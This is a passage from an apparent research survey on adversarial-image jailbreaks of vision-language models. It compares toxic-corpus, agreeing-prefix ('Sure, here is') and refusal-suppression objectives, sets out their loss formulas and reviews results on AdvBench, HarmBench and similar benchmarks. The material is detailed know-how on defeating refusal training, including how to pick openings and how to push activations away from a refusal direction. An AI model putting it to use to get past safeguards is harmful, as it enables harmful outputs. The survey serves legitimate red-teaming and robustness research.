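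The critique is much better supported on LLaVA-1.5. The corpus image raised GPT-4o's figure by 6.7 points and Llama Guard's by 8.6, about a fifth of the new image's gain in each case.

InstructBLIP is a poor model for studying refusals because the two judges disagreed about what it was doing even with an ordinary image. Llama Guard called 62.1% of InstructBLIP's responses unsafe, but GPT-4o gave only 14.3% of them its top rating of 10. GPT-4o's strict threshold doesn't explain the gap. Its average rating was 2.6, so the responses below 10 averaged about 1.4, close to the score for a full refusal.

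Some of the model's weakness may predate any attack. *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (2024) found that each of several VLMs gave harmful responses more often than the text-only model it was built on. It attributes this to training the language model to use images, which it says relaxes existing safeguards. Even adding a blank image to hostile prompts led to more harmful responses.

### Where the advantage shrinks

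Kim and colleagues call StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, the hardest of their five benchmarks. The toxicity classifiers' results support this. On InstructBLIP, Perspective API flagged 2.6% of responses with an ordinary image, 6.5% with the corpus image and 14.0% with the new one. On LLaVA-1.5, the figures were 0.5%, 1.8% and 11.9%. GPT-4o's judgments also showed a modest gain on InstructBLIP, from 43.9% with the corpus image to 53.1% with the new one.

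On LLaVA-1.5, however, the other two judges gave the opposite result. GPT-4o's figure rose from 20.8% with the corpus image to 55.0% with the new one, and Llama Guard's rose from 30.1% to 73.6%. These are the new image's largest leads across the five benchmarks. StrongREJECT may seem hard to attack only because answers to its requests seldom contain toxic words.

On RealToxicityPrompts, the two images nearly tied on LLaVA-1.5. Perspective API flagged 63.8% of continuations with the corpus image and 64.2% with the new one, up from 45.1% with an ordinary image. The new image led by only five or six points when Llama Guard or GPT-4o did the scoring. The critique predicts this small gap, because the benchmark's snippets supply the toxic context that the corpus image needs.

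The results on InstructBLIP don't match the prediction. The corpus image reached 51.6% as measured by Perspective API and the new image reached 75.0%, although the snippets were just as toxic. The simplest explanation is that the new image makes InstructBLIP use more toxic words whatever the context.

### More compliance, or more abuse?

This explanation matters because the new loss directly rewards toxic words, and two of the four judges detect little else. A rise in their scores partly measures how well the optimiser minimised the loss. The results for individual categories also support this explanation. With the new image, Perspective API found an identity attack in 35.8% of InstructBLIP's responses to AdvBench, compared with 0.4% with the corpus image. A useful answer to a request for dangerous or illegal advice would rarely insult a social group, so many of these responses were probably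 abuse instead of answers.

GPT-4o was not an independent check on this either. Its instructions are to evaluate the toxicity of the text, not whether a response carries out the request. Examples that receive a 10 include a short sentence insulting humanity and an ungrammatical string of violent words. The anti-human tirade that Wang and colleagues counted as a failure would probably have scored a 10 here.

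Fluency provides a further clue. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how natural the responses sounded, regardless of content. As they increased the new loss's weight on InstructBLIP, the success rate stayed high but fluency fell, because the output became more aggressive or obscene. They note that long runs of profanity lower the score. They chose a weight that balanced success and fluency, so the published results come from a setting that limits the problem. LLaVA-1.5 stayed fluent at every weight.

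The best evidence for weaker refusals comes from Llama Guard's classifications of LLaVA-1.5's responses. With the new image, Llama Guard classified 58.6% of the AdvBench responses as unsafe, while Perspective API flagged 14.9% as toxic. At least 43.7% of the responses were therefore classified as unsafe but not flagged as toxic. The pattern is clearer across different limits on how much the image can be changed.

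| Image shown to LLaVA-1.5 | Flagged by Detoxify | Unsafe by Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 16.9% |
| New, changes of up to 16 | 0.4% | 52.1% |
| New, changes of up to 32 | 14.6% | 57.9% |
| New, changes of up to 64 | 4.8% | 81.4% |
| New, no limit | 3.9% | 66.9% |

The share of unsafe responses does not rise and fall with the amount of toxic wording, as it should if the new image worked only by making the model abusive. The most tightly limited image produced almost no toxic wording, yet it tripled the share of unsafe responses. The image with the highest share of unsafe responses produced only a third as much toxic wording as the most toxic image. (The row for 32 comes from a single run and differs slightly from the averages given earlier.)

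JPEG compression, which shrinks photo files by discarding some of the fine detail these attacks depend on, also separates toxic wording from compliance. After the stronger of two levels of compression, Detoxify flagged none of LLaVA-1.5's AdvBench responses to the new image, but Llama Guard still classified 34.8% of them as unsafe, twice the rate for an ordinary image. Some of the compliance therefore survived after the toxic wording had disappeared. For the corpus image, Llama Guard's figure fell from 25.5% to 15.9%, no higher than for an ordinary image.

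The results on InstructBLIP give much less support. Under the same compression, the new image's unsafe rate fell from 83.6% to 65.6%, only slightly above the 62.1% for an ordinary image.

Llama Guard's label also doesn't show that the model gave a usable answer, and the paper reports no human scoring of whether the responses met the requests. The paper's examples from LLaVA-1.5 are mostly on topic and read like real answers. But the researchers chose these examples and masked the harmful details for safety, so a reader can't tell whether the instructions would have worked. One InstructBLIP example is a list of seven steps, each only a few words long.

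### Which change made the difference?

The new loss differs from the corpus loss in that its context is harmless and its targets are all toxic words. The corpus loss also rewards the many ordinary words in a hateful sentence, such as "are" and "the". Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to the harmless context, but they changed the targets at the same time.

Two more images would help separate the explanations. One would use the same 132 toxic words after hateful phrases. If it did as well as the new image, the harmless context would not be the cause. The other would use harmless phrases followed by harmless but absurd words. This would test whether the image disturbs the model generally, as would a harmless corpus, which the original study lacked.

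The closest test in the paper involves text. Kim and colleagues optimised a suffix, a string of tokens that follows the user's request, to make the model write "Sure" after harmless phrases such as "Humans need clean air". This keeps the harmless context but drops the toxic words. They paired the suffix with the new image and compared it with a standard suffix optimised for longer agreeing sentences. On AdvBench, success rose from 82.7% to 87.9% on InstructBLIP and from 61.5% to 69.6% on LLaVA-1.5. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, success barely changed on either model. Harmless context may therefore help a little without toxic targets, at least in a text attack, but this comparison changes both the target and the context.

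The same experiment shows how much the new image adds when a suffix is already pushing the model to agree. With the standard suffix, replacing the corpus image with the new one raised success on LLaVA-1.5 from 37.1% to 61.5% on AdvBench and from 38.5% to 59.5% on HarmBench. On InstructBLIP, it made almost no difference on AdvBench (81.9% to 82.7%) and slightly lowered success on HarmBench (69.5% to 67.5%), because the suffix had already overcome whatever refusals InstructBLIP had.

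The way the researchers chose the finished image is also a problem. They compared different stopping points for the new image on AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the benchmarks they then used to report its results, and picked the ones that did well, but they gave the corpus image a fixed length of optimisation. On InstructBLIP, Llama Guard's figure for the new image on AdvBench ranged from 68.5% to 85.0% across five stopping points, and at three of them it was below the corpus image's 77.9%. On LLaVA-1.5 it varied even more, from 39.2% to 67.3%, but stayed well above the corpus image's 25.5%. The new image's lead on LLaVA-1.5 therefore doesn't depend on the stopping point, while its small lead on InstructBLIP by Llama Guard's count may. No independent replication of either result has been found.

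Transfer to other models was uneven. On MiniGPT-4, images made on InstructBLIP succeeded on 61.2% of AdvBench requests when optimized with the new loss, compared with 47.9% with the corpus loss. On the original LLaVA, which here uses Llama 2 rather than Vicuna as its language model, the same two images reached 14.8% and 12.9%. Across three benchmarks and two source models, images made with the new loss never led by more than four points on LLaVA. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary image, so it is possible that neither loss had any effect on LLaVA.

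## What does forcing an agreeing opening achieve?

An image optimised on toxic words can make a model abusive without making it more helpful. A prefix objective instead optimises the image to elicit the start of a cooperative reply, such as "Sure, here is", and leaves the model to write the harmful content. Researchers have used this objective on VLMs since 2023. *DIVA* (2026), which attacks VLMs that write by filling in masked words over several steps, optimises images towards a small set of stock agreeing phrases.

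### From text suffixes to images

The usual form of the objective comes from a text attack. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, searched for a suffix that would make a model begin its reply by agreeing. For each harmful request $x_i$, the target $a_i$ is "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. With an image $v$ in place of the suffix, the loss over $n$ requests is

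$$L_{\text{prefix}}(v) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(a_i \mid v, x_i)$$

They considered using a complete harmful answer as the target but decided against it. Many different answers would satisfy a request, and the model may assign some of them a far higher probability than the one the researcher wrote. A complete answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a suffix that worked on many.

Users had already tried this idea in hand-written jailbreaks by telling a chatbot to start with "sure". That did little by itself. When Zou and colleagues added such an instruction to 388 requests, the success rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7% on the 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and from 8.0% to 13.1% on the 2023 version of GPT-4. Optimisation did much more on open models, where they could compute gradients. They optimised a separate suffix for each model on 25 requests, and succeeded on 98% of new requests to Vicuna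 and 84% of new requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat.

Restating the user's request in the target ties the model's agreement to that request. If the target were only the word "Sure", the search could find a suffix that means "never mind, tell me a joke", and the model would agree to that instead. Zou and colleagues note that attacks on VLMs had often needed only a single target token, which they attribute to the greater freedom an image gives the optimiser.

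Some image attacks omit the restatement. Rahmatullaev and colleagues used the same target, "Sure, here it is", for all 150 of their training questions, 100 of which were harmless. The finished image made models open with that phrase whatever the user asked. *VisInject* (2026), which reimplements the attack, attributes this generality to averaging the loss over many different questions.

### Why the first few words matter

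*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) offers an explanation for why agreeing openings work. The paper studied only text models and found that refusal training had mainly changed how a reply begins.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" reports that 96.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies to 330 harmful instructions began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The paper also tested the base versions of Llama-2 and Gemma, which had no refusal training, by starting their replies with the first words of a refusal. The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama-2, depending on the wording, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. A base model's training data contains many refusals, so the model continues a refusal that has been started for it. Training can therefore make a model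 look safe by changing little more than the first few words of its replies.

To check whether real training had produced this shortcut, they compared each chat model's predictions with its base model's at every position in a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later on. Neither common training method does much to prevent this. In supervised fine-tuning, the example refusals people write don't begin with half of a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening that could be penalised.

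Once a reply has a harmful opening, a model trained like this has little to stop it from continuing. When Qi and colleagues supplied the start of a harmful answer and let Llama-2-7B-Chat continue, the share of harmful replies rose from almost nothing to 42.1% with five supplied tokens, 51.5% with ten and 57.0% with 40. Most of the increase came from the first five tokens, so a short target can be enough.

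The supplied tokens came from actual harmful answers, though, so they constrain the rest of the reply more than "Sure, here is" does. Even after 40 such tokens, 43% of the replies were not harmful.

Training can also reduce this weakness. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model with 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off partway and turns into a refusal. Supplied openings then succeeded less than 5% of the time. The suffix attack of Zou and colleagues remained more effective, though its success rate on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%, possibly because a suffix, like an image, stays in the model's context for the whole reply and can keep affecting it after the opening.

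More recent training also affects later parts of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that suppresses unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training at positions 20 to 100 and better resists supplied openings. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal state still differs between harmful and harmless text deep into a reply, and that the difference becomes very clear if one inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Both results concern text, but if VLM developers adopt such methods, an attacker will gain less from controlling the first few words.

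### What the loss leaves out

Let $q$ be the probability that the model writes the target opening, and $r$ the probability that a reply with this opening goes on to comply. Such replies add $q \times r$ to the success rate. The prefix loss depends only on $q$. Once an image has brought $q$ close to 1, the success rate is roughly $r$, and lowering the loss further can improve it only by chance. The image may well raise or lower $r$ too, but the loss doesn't favor either change.

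In *Image Hijacks*, an early image study, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) attacked a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-13B-Chat. They wrote that a jailbreak image would ideally make the model answer as its base version would have done before safety training. Because an attacker may not have the base version, they used an agreeing opening as a stand-in. They optimised images on AdvBench requests paired with openings such as "Sure, here is", tried them on 100 other requests, and graded the replies by hand, counting a reply as a success if it made a reasonable effort to do what the user had asked.

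A separate attack optimised images to make the model answer every message with one fixed sentence. A reply counted as a success only if it matched that sentence exactly, so this attack measures how precisely an image can control the model's wording.

| Largest change to a colour value (0 to 255 scale) | Fixed sentence reproduced | Harmful request answered |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 0% | 4% |
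| 2 | 0% | 8% |
| 4 | 94% | 76% |
| 8 | 99% | 92% |
| 16 | 99% | 92% |
| 32 | 100% | 90% |
| No limit | 100% | 64% |

Without the limit, the optimiser had more freedom and still controlled the wording perfectly, but the jailbreak's successes fell from 90 in 100 to 64. That drop is too large to be explained by the choice of test requests. After reading the failures, Bailey and colleagues suspected that the image had overfitted, so that the model reproduced the training target exactly but did not go on to answer the request. In the terms above, $q$ stayed high while $r$ fell. They don't report how many of the 36 failures fit this pattern, so overfitting remains a plausible guess. A text suffix optimised on the same data reached 82%, worse than the images with moderate limits but better than the one with none.

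Besides optimising images, Rahmatullaev and colleagues ran a test that can separate the two factors. They wrote "Sure, here it is" at the start of the model's reply themselves, which sets $q$ to 1 and measures $r$ with no image present. The figures are success rates in per cent on SafeBench, a set of harmful requests, for four models from 2023 and 2024.

| | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3.2 | Qwen2-VL | LLaVA-1.5 |
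|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 18.5 |
| Phrase supplied, no image | 40.1 | 14.7 | 16.0 | 45.3 |
| Image optimised for the phrase | 20.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 43.2 |

If the image did nothing except produce the phrase, the last two rows would match. They roughly match for LLaVA-1.5. For Llama-3.2 and Qwen2-VL, the image succeeded about three times as often as the bare phrase, so it must also have weakened the model's resistance beyond the opening. For Phi-3.5, the image succeeded half as often as the phrase. Either the image often failed to produce the phrase, or it made the rest of the reply less harmful.

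The judging method limits what we can conclude from these numbers. Rahmatullaev and colleagues showed the judge each reply without the request, to keep the assessment impartial. The judge could therefore detect harmful text but not whether the text answered the request.

### Does a matched opening lead to an answer?

In *JPS*, Chen, Cui and colleagues (2025) measured the opening and the answer separately. They optimised images towards a phrase that begins "I am happy to help you with that" on three models from 2023 and 2024 (InternVL2, Qwen2-VL and MiniGPT-4). By the end, all three models opened almost every reply with the phrase. In the comparison runs without what the paper calls target guidance, none of them ever did.

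Target guidance is a sentence in the user's message that tells the model to start with the phrase. The 0% appears to come from images that Chen and colleagues also optimised towards the phrase, but without that sentence, so comparing the two results shows the effect of the written instruction rather than of optimising the image. They added the instruction because a phrase with a very low initial probability is slow to optimise towards, and the instruction raises that probability before the image has changed. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) pairs its agreeing targets with a similar instruction.

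Images can force an opening on their own despite the 0%, as Rahmatullaev and colleagues' images consistently did. The images without the instruction may have needed more steps, since Chen and colleagues' runs converged in about 20 and they note that earlier attacks could take thousands.

They measure the answer with the malicious intent fulfilment rate. A reasoning model first identifies what the requester wants, then considers whether the reply addresses that aim and whether its information is specific and feasible enough to use. It then judges the intent fulfilled or not fulfilled. A useful answer still counts as fulfilled if it ends with a warning.

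They had good reason to want a stricter measure. When they paired harmful requests with replies to different requests, Llama Guard 3 still classified 98% of the pairs as successful attacks, and the classifier supplied with HarmBench classified 62% that way. They also show that a reply can open with agreement and still evade the request. Under a rival attack, a model asked to help spread hateful conspiracy theories began with "Sure, here is" but then explained why such stories spread and how to limit the damage.

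The paper defines the fulfilment rate in two ways, as a share of all requests and as a share of the replies already judged harmful. Only the first definition fits the published numbers. In one test with 200 requests and no attack, the harmful rate was 6.0% and the fulfilment rate was 6.5%, or 12 harmful replies and 13 fulfilled requests.

The full method also uses a "steering" prompt, a longer text that other language models refined to draw out specific, relevant answers. The HarmBench results show the separate contributions of the image and the prompt.

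| | InternVL2: harmful | Fulfilled | Qwen2-VL: harmful | Fulfilled | MiniGPT-4: harmful | Fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering prompt without the image | 18.5% | 14.5% | 42.5% | 36.5% | 96.5% | 83.5% |
| Image without the steering prompt | 80.5% | 74.0% | 81.0% | 74.5% | 84.0% | 75.5% |
| Both | 93.5% | 86.5% | 89.5% | 76.5% | 98.0% | 83.0% |

The middle row is the best evidence that images optimized with the prefix objective can produce real compliance. About three quarters of the requests got an answer that the stricter judge rated useful, and few of the harmful replies were empty. MiniGPT-4 adds little evidence, because the prompt alone did as well as the prompt and image together. On InternVL2, most of the effect came from the image.

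Chen and colleagues also tested Wang and colleagues' method, which optimises an image and a text suffix together. On InternVL2, with a larger set of requests, it produced harmful replies 79.4% of the time but fulfilled only 38.6% of requests. The two rates come from different judges, so part of the gap may reflect a difference in strictness. Strictness can't explain the whole gap, though, because *JPS* scored 93.1% and 88.7% with the same two judges.

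### Replies that agree and then give nothing

The closest study of failures after a successful opening, *AdvPrefix*, uses only text attacks. Zhu and colleagues ran the suffix attack of Zou and colleagues against four chat models from 2023 and 2024, with 50 requests from AdvBench. They labelled 800 replies by hand, using the same strict standard of success as in their ideal objective, and found that the attack failed about 90% of the time on every model.

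The models failed in different ways. These percentages come from a judge that Zhu and colleagues built and checked against their own labels.

| Model | Success | Refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 13.0% | 72.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3 | 12.8% | 45.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1 | 16.8% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| Gemma-2 | 11.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% |

An incomplete reply stops after the agreeing sentence or follows it with a disclaimer that withdraws the offer. An unfaithful reply is long enough but doesn't address the request as meant. One model answered a question about planting a bomb with gardening advice. Another moved the request into the plot of a video game.

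Zhu and colleagues call the objective misspecified, because a low loss is compatible with all of these replies. The probability of an opening $a$ is the sum of the probabilities of every reply that starts with it:

$$p(a \mid v, x) = \sum_{c} p(a \oplus c \mid v, x)$$

Here $c$ is any continuation, $a \oplus c$ is the opening followed by that continuation, and $v$ again stands in for their text prompt. The sum includes detailed harmful answers, jokes and replies that end after one sentence, and an optimiser can raise it through any of them.

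They grouped the attacks by final loss to test this. Attacks with a lower loss led to fewer refusals, as expected, but incomplete and unfaithful replies replaced the refusals, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. In these failures the opening appears but the answer doesn't follow, whereas in the failure Liao and Sun described, the opening never appears because its first token remains unlikely.

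Zhu and colleagues ruled out the possibility that a weak optimiser was producing suffixes that confused the models. They wrote the standard opening directly into the reply, as Rahmatullaev and colleagues did. The refusals disappeared, but the success rate rose only slightly above that of the attack. $r$ was already low for these models, and further optimisation towards that opening would not have raised it.

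They suspect that developers had trained the newer models to handle "Sure, here is", the standard target since 2023. Such training could teach a model either to avoid the phrase or to recover after writing it, which would explain why Gemma-2 almost never refused outright but also almost never helped. The results also differ from those of Qi and colleagues, who got harmful replies from Llama-2 more than half the time by supplying the start of a real harmful answer. The two groups used different requests and judges, but the contrast suggests that the content of an opening matters at least as much as its agreeable tone.

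### Choosing an opening that suits the model

Zhu and colleagues also argue that the objective is overconstrained because it requires the same fixed phrase from every model. Llama-3 tends to start with "Here" and rarely with "Sure", so some of the optimisation goes towards producing a word that adds nothing. When they shortened the target to "Here is", the final loss was consistently lower. They report in the main text that success rates also rose, but a caption describes the rates as unchanged or slightly better. The more natural phrase evidently made the optimisation easier, but that alone didn't produce many more answers.

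Their remedy is to choose openings separately for each request and each model. They generate candidates with models that have little or no refusal training, guided by the target model's own word preferences so that the phrasing sounds natural to it. They cut the results to various lengths and discard any that start with a refusal. They then measure two things about each candidate $a$. One is $\hat r(a)$, the share of successful replies when they supply the opening and let the target model finish. The other is how probable the opening already is before any attack. A weighted sum combines them:

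$$\text{score}(a) = w \log \hat r(a) + \log p(a \mid x)$$

With $w = 1$, the score would be the logarithm of $p(a \mid x) \times \hat r(a)$, which is roughly the chance that the model would use this opening and then comply without an attack. Zhu and colleagues give $\hat r$ more weight, which makes sense because the attack will later raise the probability of the opening but cannot directly improve what follows it. The two measures often conflict because longer openings usually lead to better answers, but the model is less likely to write them.

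An attacker can also accept any one of several openings. For a set $A$, the loss is then

$$-\log \sum_{a \in A} p(a \mid v, x)$$

This has the same form as the ideal objective, with a handful of openings in place of every successful reply.

According to the paper's abstract, the new targets raised attack success on Llama-3 from 14% to 80%. The introduction gives an increase from 16% to 70%, which is also correct but describes a different attack.

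| What the optimiser could change (Llama-3, text only) | Standard opening | One selected opening | Four selected openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suffix of 20 tokens | 12.8% | 54.6% | 54.0% |
| A suffix of 40 tokens | 16.4% | 69.7% | 70.0% |
| The whole prompt, 40 tokens | 14.1% | 79.5% | Not reported |

A longer suffix added about 15 points to the success rate with a selected opening but made little difference with the standard one, so more optimisation helps only when the target is well chosen. Selecting the opening mattered far more than using several, which made no difference on Llama-3. Using four openings helped most clearly on Llama-3.1 with the shorter suffix, where success rose from 45.0% to 60.0%.

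The same judge helped choose the openings and scored the attacks, which could have inflated the new method's scores. A separate classifier from the StrongREJECT project also shows a gain in the last row, from 14.5% to 84.2%, so the judge isn't responsible for it. However, a successful reply isn't necessarily dangerous. Zhu and colleagues note that none of the replies contained materially harmful information beyond what is already on the internet.

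### What should carry over to pixels?

Zhu and colleagues did not attack any VLMs, and an image gives an optimiser much more power than a suffix does. Carlini and colleagues showed how weak the text attacks of early 2023 were by testing two of them on puzzles in which the attack had to make GPT-2 write a certain rare word. They had confirmed by brute force that each puzzle had a solution. The better attack solved 11.1% of the puzzles, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. A month later, Zou and colleagues published a much stronger attack, but it still has to swap whole tokens one at a time.

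The complaint about unnatural phrases should therefore matter less for images. Bailey and colleagues' images could make a model recite an arbitrary sentence, so the difference between "Sure" and "Here" is unlikely to stop them. The complaint may still matter when the image can change very little, since the same images failed completely when the change was limited to 2, or when the optimisation is short, as in *JPS*.

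The loss is the same for images as for text, so it is misspecified for both. A stronger optimiser may make the problem worse. When Zhu and colleagues let the text optimiser rewrite the whole prompt for Gemma-2, refusals fell from 4.0% to 0.7%, but success also fell, from 11.2% to 7.4%. That comparison exaggerates the danger for images, because the rewritten prompt no longer contained the user's request, and without it a model can easily go off topic. An image attack leaves the request in plain text. But Bailey and colleagues also kept the request, and their unrestricted image still got fewer answers than the images with limits of 4 to 32.

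The text study's very low success rates are unlikely to carry over to image attacks. Chen and colleagues got useful answers to about three quarters of requests with one fixed phrase and an image, on models about as old as those in the text study.

For images, it is less clear whether several openings work better than one. In one version of their attack, Rahmatullaev and colleagues drew the target for each optimisation step at random from a set of agreeing replies. This averages the separate losses, so it rewards making all of the replies likely, whereas the loss of Zhu and colleagues requires only one to be likely. Even so, on single models, success rose from 20.5% to 93.4% on Phi-3.5, from 43.2% to 87.3% on LLaVA-1.5, by 17 points on Llama-3.2 and by 25 points on Qwen2-VL.

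The advantage vanished when each image was optimised on three models at once. Each method produced four such images, and testing each image on its three models gave twelve results per method. The single phrase averaged 60.7% and the varied replies 59.6%, and each method won six of the twelve comparisons. The single-phrase images had also improved. On Phi-3.5 and LLaVA-1.5, every single-phrase image optimised on three models beat the one optimised for that model alone. This is consistent with the overfitting that Bailey and colleagues suspected, since an image is harder to overfit to one phrase on one model if it must also work on other models, produce several phrases or stay close to a photograph. The judge did not see the requests, however, so other explanations remain possible, including that the varied targets merely made the replies sound more harmful.

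None of these image studies chose its openings by how well the model followed through on them, which was the step that helped most in text. A researcher can test for this follow-through without optimisation by supplying each candidate opening and reading what comes next. Repeating the test with the finished image would show whether the image raised or lowered $r$.

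## Can an image be trained against refusal instead of towards an answer?

A refusal-suppression objective makes wording such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" less likely, without favouring an agreeing opening over the many other ways to begin a reply that isn't a refusal. The optimiser no longer has to make the model produce an unnatural phrase, but it also loses the little guidance that the phrase gave.

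### Making a phrase less likely

The obvious loss is the usual one with its sign reversed, so that the optimiser lowers $\log p(r \mid v, x)$, where $r$ is a refusal phrase. *Don't Say No* (2024), which covers text attacks, warns that this loss has no lower bound. As the phrase becomes less likely, the loss can swamp any other term. Cutting the probability of a refusal from 90% to 5% lowers the loss by 2.9. Cutting it from 5% to 0.01% lowers the loss by another 6.2, although that prevents at most five more refusals in 100.

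The paper's remedy is the unlikelihood loss, which earlier researchers designed to steer language models away from unwanted text. For a single phrase, it is

$$L_{\text{refusal}}(v) = -\log\bigl(1 - p(r \mid v, x)\bigr)$$

This loss falls from 2.30 to 0.05 as the phrase's probability drops from 90% to 5%, and it can fall only another 0.05 after that. A phrase that is already unlikely therefore has little effect on the optimisation.

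A model can refuse in many different words, so the attacker also needs a list of phrases to make unlikely, and the list is never complete. Causing refusal is easier, because only one refusal has to become likely. *Leave My Images Alone* (2026) optimises images to make VLMs refuse to analyse them, in order to protect the images' owners. For each image, the method picks one of ten stock refusals and raises its probability.

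### Where the freed probability goes

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time in wording that the list covers. The other 10% of replies are made up of useful answers (4% of all replies), evasions, including refusals in wording that the list misses (4%), and nonsense (2%). An image then reduces the listed refusals to 5%. Each row below shows a possible result, using invented figures.

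| | Listed refusals | Useful answers | Evasions | Nonsense | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90% | 4% | 4% | 2% | 2.30 |
| Image A | 5% | 80% | 10% | 5% | 0.05 |
| Image B | 5% | 10% | 80% | 5% | 0.05 |
| Image C | 5% | 5% | 10% | 80% | 0.05 |
| Image D | 5% | 38% | 38% | 19% | 0.05 |

Only image A is a good jailbreak, but all four images have the same loss, and a test that looks for refusal phrases would score them all at 95%. Image D lowers only the scores of refusal wording, so the remaining replies share the freed probability in their existing proportions. A model that mostly evades when it doesn't refuse will therefore mostly evade after the attack. Real images change many things at once, so even this split isn't guaranteed.

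*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case that looks like a mixture of B and C. Its replacement attacks, which don't optimise any pixels, swap a harmful object or word in a picture for a harmless one, then ask the model to work out what belongs there and carry out a task involving it. In one of these attacks, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL refused only 1.9% of the time, misunderstood the task 62.6% of the time, complied partially 4.5% and complied fully 31.0%. The 235-billion-parameter version gave nearly the same split. Much of the misunderstanding comes from the puzzle itself, so the proportions won't carry over to ordinary jailbreak images, which don't involve one, but the gap between not refusing and complying might.

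*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports a similar gap for text suffixes, each optimised on 22 requests to steer a small model away from refusing.

| Model and requests | Replies without refusal phrases | Replies judged jailbroken |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, training requests | 21 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Gemma-2-2B, new requests | 14 of 22 | 7 of 22 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, training requests | 22 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
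| Qwen3-1.7B, new requests | 22 of 22 | 13 of 22 |

In every row, at least two fifths of the replies without refusal phrases did not count as jailbreaks. Models this small may have been unable to answer some of the requests.

### Adding a positive target

Most attackers who penalise refusals also reward some other response. The combined loss that Rando and colleagues tried on images is the probability that the response opens with a refusal minus the probability that it opens with agreement. Each probability lies between 0 and 1, so both terms are bounded, unlike the plain reversed loss. Under this combined loss, images B and C would score worse than A unless their evasions and nonsense happened to begin with agreement.

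*Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) describes a loss that rewards an agreeing reply and adds a contrastive term favouring that reply over a refusal. The stated aim is to avoid refusals without producing nonsense. The contrastive term can't ensure this alone. If agreement has a probability of 1% and refusal 0.01%, agreement is 100 times as likely as refusal, but almost 99% of replies are something else. The separate reward for agreement is needed to make agreement likely overall. The attack adjusts vectors placed before the text, where an image's vectors would go, and real pixels may not be able to produce the same vectors.

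Penalising refusals at the start of a reply doesn't help when the model agrees first and refuses afterwards. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, address this in text attacks by moving the penalty. They first collect refusals from the model itself by sending it the harmful request with random suffixes. Their first loss, for a suffix $s$, an agreeing opening $a$ and one of the collected refusals $r$, is

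$$-\log p(a \mid x, s) + \alpha \log p(r \mid x, s, a)$$

The second term is the plain reversed loss with a small weight $\alpha$. It supplies the opening by teacher forcing and measures how likely the refusal is to come next. Once the model writes the opening itself, the method switches to a second loss, which replaces $r$ with the continuation the model has just produced. This loss is meant for replies that repeat the opening and then give something harmless, such as a program with a dangerous name that does nothing dangerous. If refusals return for several steps in a row, the method switches back to the first loss.

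The second loss still only pushes away from a bad reply. It works as a search because the optimiser keeps generating replies and rejecting them until one passes a harmfulness check, which takes more compute than scoring a fixed target.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, the attack reached 100% success after an average of 243 steps. But the comparison meant to test the refusal penalty changed two things at once. With an improved search and a target that made the model admit its answer was harmful, the attack succeeded 65% of the time. Xu and colleagues then removed the admission and added the refusal penalty, and success rose to 100%. Either change could be responsible. Adding the second loss couldn't raise success any further, but it reduced the average from 261 steps to 243.

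They also attacked a VLM, Qwen2.5-VL, and succeeded on 95% of requests, compared with 90% for an earlier method. That attack used a text suffix too, so it doesn't show how the loss would work on pixels. A useful image experiment would optimise three images on the same model, one against refusals, one towards an opening and one for both. A judge would then check whether the replies answer the requests. None of the image studies discussed here ran this experiment.

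### Pushing against refusal inside the network

An attacker can target the internal signal that precedes a refusal instead of a list of refusal phrases. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified such a signal in text models. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a vector of activations for each token. Subtracting the average vector for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones gives a direction. The model usually refuses prompts whose activations lie far along this direction, and removing the direction from its weights largely disables refusal while leaving its text coherent.

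If $h(v, x)$ is the activation vector at a chosen layer and token, and $d$ is the refusal direction, an attacker can minimise the cosine similarity between them:

$$L_{\text{direction}}(v) = \frac{h(v,x) \cdot d}{\lVert h(v,x)\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

This needs only one pass over the prompt, with no target text or generated reply. But as with the token version, the loss doesn't depend on what the model writes afterwards. Arditi and colleagues caution that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. If so, an image that suppressed it might make the model lose track of what the user is asking for and willingly answer a milder question.

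Text attacks give some reason to expect the objective to work. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, of the suffix properties it examined, how far a suffix shifts activations away from the refusal direction correlated most strongly with success on other models. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, put the cosine similarity directly into the loss of a text attack, though mainly to get past a jailbreak detector.

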